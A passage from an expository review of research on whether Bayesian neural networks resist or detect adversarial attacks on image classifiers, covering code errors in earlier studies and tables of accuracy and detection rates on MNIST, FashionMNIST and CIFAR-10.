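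In the infinite-width limit, the network's average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. If the similarity is a function g of the dot product, its slope in a direction v is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\,g(x\cdot x_n) = g'(x\cdot x_n)\,(v\cdot x_n)$$

When v is perpendicular to the subspace that contains the data, v · xₙ is zero for every training input, and the slope of the average along v is also zero. This part of the proof holds for any amount of data. The slope along the subspace vanishes only if the network also has very low loss there.

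Images of digits do not form a linear subspace, since the average of an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 is not an image of a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, where a prediction depends mostly on nearby training points. Even exact cancellation applies only at a single point. For example, if the average prediction is 1 − 8u² at a distance u from the data, its slope is zero at u = 0, but its sign changes at about u = 0.35.

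Cancellation would not make the detector work either. In the earlier two-weight model, the mean-field fit has the exact means, so its average prediction has no slope along the unseen direction (1, 1), but its variance along that direction is still only a tenth of the correct value.

### Experiments that seemed to confirm it

Carbone and colleagues tested networks fitted with HMC and with mean-field inference. The average gradient shrank as they included more sampled networks. When an iterative attack could change each MNIST pixel by at most 0.1, the HMC network kept 97.0% accuracy and the mean-field network kept 93.8%.

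They also moved every pixel up or down at random by the same amount, which cut the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%. They took the gradient attacks' failure to do more damage than this as support for the theory. But it also shows that the attacks missed more harmful changes within the limit, so the high accuracy under those attacks cannot measure robustness.

Bortolussi and colleagues found weaker evidence of robustness for mean-field networks than for HMC networks. Across more than 1,000 networks, higher accuracy tended to go with greater robustness under HMC but with less robustness under mean-field inference. They suggest that mean-field variances can be so small that the network behaves much like an ordinary one. In their later test on MNIST, with a different architecture, an iterative attack failed on 86.4% of images for HMC, 50.8% for mean-field inference and 33.4% for ordinary training.

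### Errors in the earlier tests

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind these studies and found several errors:

- **Applying softmax twice.** Bayesian networks average probabilities, but standard attack software expects logits and applies the softmax function itself. A ten-class prediction of 100% then comes out as 23%, which weakens the attack.
- **Averaging in the wrong place.** Carbone and colleagues averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, although the classifier uses the average prediction. If three networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, the average loss is 3.14, which looks like a successful attack. The average probability is still 0.6, so with two classes the prediction is correct.
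- **Numerical overflow.** Very large logits in the same study turned many gradients into exact zeros.
- **Leaks between groups of images.** Smith and Gal's code left batch normalisation in training mode, so each group of images was rescaled using its own statistics. It also cut noisy photographs with pixel values up to 255 down to a range of 0 to 1. This made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty, which flattered the detector because they counted as good inputs.

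After the corrections, detection on the cat and dog images was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. On MNIST, accuracy under an iterative attack was 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for mean-field inference. Carbone and colleagues had reported 97.0% and 93.8%, respectively.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the errors, because Feng and colleagues used a pixel limit of 0.3 and Carbone and colleagues used 0.1, but the conclusion does not depend on that comparison. The code for another study, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), attacked a single randomly drawn network. With the limit fixed at 0.3, corrections to that test cut accuracy under a one-step attack from 25.3% to 8.6%. Feng and colleagues also varied the limit in their own experiments and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller values. They accept the theory about infinite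 networks and dispute only that it explains the experiments.

### Accuracy under working attacks

For their own tests, Feng and colleagues trained networks with mean-field inference, Monte Carlo dropout, HMC and function-space inference, which applies the divergence penalty to the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The pixel limits were 0.3, 0.1 and about 0.03, respectively. Each table cell shows accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the iterative attack.

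| Inference method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-field | 99.2% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 94.8% → 5.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 5.4% | 94.1% → 4.2% |
| Function-space | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 93.5% → 5.2% |
| HMC | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.3% → 6.7% | Not tested |

An ordinary convolutional network retained 1.1% accuracy on MNIST and 8.0% on FashionMNIST, slightly more than any of the Bayesian networks. Under the one-step attack on MNIST, its accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.6% for the mean-field network. Averaging over weights therefore did not help the networks predict the correct labels under attack.

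### Detection under attack

A detector could still be useful if it flagged these errors. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, using predictive entropy as the suspicion score. They measured accuracy averaged over rejection rates. If every attacked image is misclassified, this average ranges from about 15% for the worst possible detector to 85% for a perfect one.

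They ran the same test on unfamiliar images, using FashionMNIST for MNIST, MNIST for FashionMNIST, and house numbers for CIFAR-10. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the predictions for them look certain. In the table, "label attack" means an iterative attack on the label alone, and "combined attack" means one that also lowers the uncertainty.

| Familiar data and method | Adversarial, one-step | Adversarial, label attack | Adversarial, combined attack | Unfamiliar, unaltered | Unfamiliar, attacked |
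| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, mean-field | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| FashionMNIST, mean-field | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 75.3% | 16.8% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 77.1% | 21.4% |
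| FashionMNIST, function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 15.2% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Uncertainty rises under the one-step attack. On MNIST, the mean-field network classified 50.9% of the mixed images correctly before any rejection. Random rejection would average the same, while the network's detector reached 75.0%. The function-space network reached 88.5%, but random rejection would already have averaged 70.6% because that network still classified 41.9% of the attacked images correctly.

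The iterative attack that targeted only the label made every detector except HMC on MNIST perform worse than random. An attacker can therefore defeat the uncertainty score without knowing it exists by making the network confident in the wrong answer, as Smith and Gal's bound suggests.

The results for unfamiliar images are more relevant to the detectors in the previous section. The mean-field detector was almost perfect on unaltered images of clothes, but after the attack it mostly rejected digits and accepted clothes. On CIFAR-10, all three detectors performed about as badly as possible.

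With this failure, a defender who flags inputs scoring above a fixed threshold would miss the attacked inputs and still get the usual false alarms. If a reviewer instead checks the 200 inputs with the highest scores, all 200 may be good.

These tests are limited because they measured only predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues say they found no evidence that mutual information does better, and their corrected cats-and-dogs test supports this for dropout, but they give no separate mean-field results for mutual information. The bound on mutual information does not show whether it would do better for mean-field networks, since clean images also have very low values.

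### Why random weights are not enough

Sampling weights makes individual predictions random, but their average is an ordinary function of the input. An attacker who knows the fitted distribution can estimate that function's slope from other samples, without knowing which networks the detector drew. Feng and colleagues used only 10 samples at each step of their attacks, against predictions that averaged 100. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the randomness mainly adds to the attacker's computation. If the detector keeps one fixed set of networks, as recommended earlier for stable scores, its predictions are no longer random.

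The suspicion score comes from the same networks and also changes smoothly with the input, so an attacker can target it too. A test that uses only attacks on the label measures how the score responds to a side effect of those attacks, which an attacker trying to avoid being flagged may be able to remove. The test therefore has to include an attacker who knows the averaging method, the score and the threshold.

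Hiding a network's weights from an attacker may not help much. Rawat and colleagues found that attacks computed on a separate, ordinary network easily fooled their Bayesian networks. Uncertainty still rose in that test, so hiding the weights might make the uncertainty score harder to suppress, though Feng and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness until the tester has ruled out a faulty test. Some warning signs are:

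- Many gradients are exactly zero.
- An iterative attack does less damage than a one-step attack or random noise.
- Accuracy stays high even when the pixel limit allows the attacker to erase the image.

Feng and colleagues also recommend keeping normalisation layers fixed while leaving weight sampling on, and trying a standard suite of stronger attacks if the simple ones fail. They cite a proof that a reliable detector could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, though this would take a great deal of computation. A claim that a detector catches adversarial examples therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim that a classifier resists them.

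### Tests from 2025

More recent work mostly supports this verdict. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked the uncertainty estimates of variational networks, using digits as familiar data and printed letters as unfamiliar data. Raising the entropy of predictions on digits was easy and made the detector nearly useless. Lowering it on letters was harder, although Feng and colleagues had done the equivalent with images of clothes. By raising the uncertainty scores of good inputs, an attacker could overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms but would not get any bad inputs accepted.

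Kose and colleagues trained a Bayesian ResNet-18 to recognise deepfakes. Under attack, its accuracy was between 0% and 3.1% on each of five sets of fakes.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) repeats the older claim. It reports that dropout uncertainty on a face-attribute classifier rises sharply under one-step and iterative attacks, and calls this uncertainty a reliable signal for flagging inputs. Those attacks try only to change the predicted label, so the result does not show what would happen if an attacker also tried to lower the uncertainty. The result still conflicts with Feng and colleagues' finding that attacks on the label alone can defeat a detector. The difference could come from the data, the attack strength or an error like those found in earlier code.

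Another response is to train the network on simulated attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) does this with variational networks and tests them against several attacks, including Feng and colleagues' combined attack. It evaluates accuracy and the log probability of the correct label, neither of which measures how many attacked inputs a detector would flag. Any robustness gained this way would come at least partly from the training, so it would not support the claim that weight uncertainty is enough by itself.

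### The case for better inference

The HMC results do not rule out that a better posterior would make a better detector. On MNIST, HMC scored 60.2% under the combined attack, while the other methods scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. It also did best on FashionMNIST, though still worse than random rejection. Feng and colleagues could run HMC only on a small convolutional network, with 100,000 parameters by their count, so its behaviour on larger networks is unknown.

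Their HMC runs may also approximate the exact posterior poorly. The appendix describes 100 retained samples, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. In a standard setup, a weight that the data do not constrain would move by about 0.02 between samples and about 0.2 over all 100, which may be too little to explore the posterior. These settings may belong to a different run, since the appendix gives an accuracy of about 96% for them while the main results list 99.3%. A longer run on the same small network would be a fairer test of whether exact inference helps, but it would not make the mean-field detector work any better.
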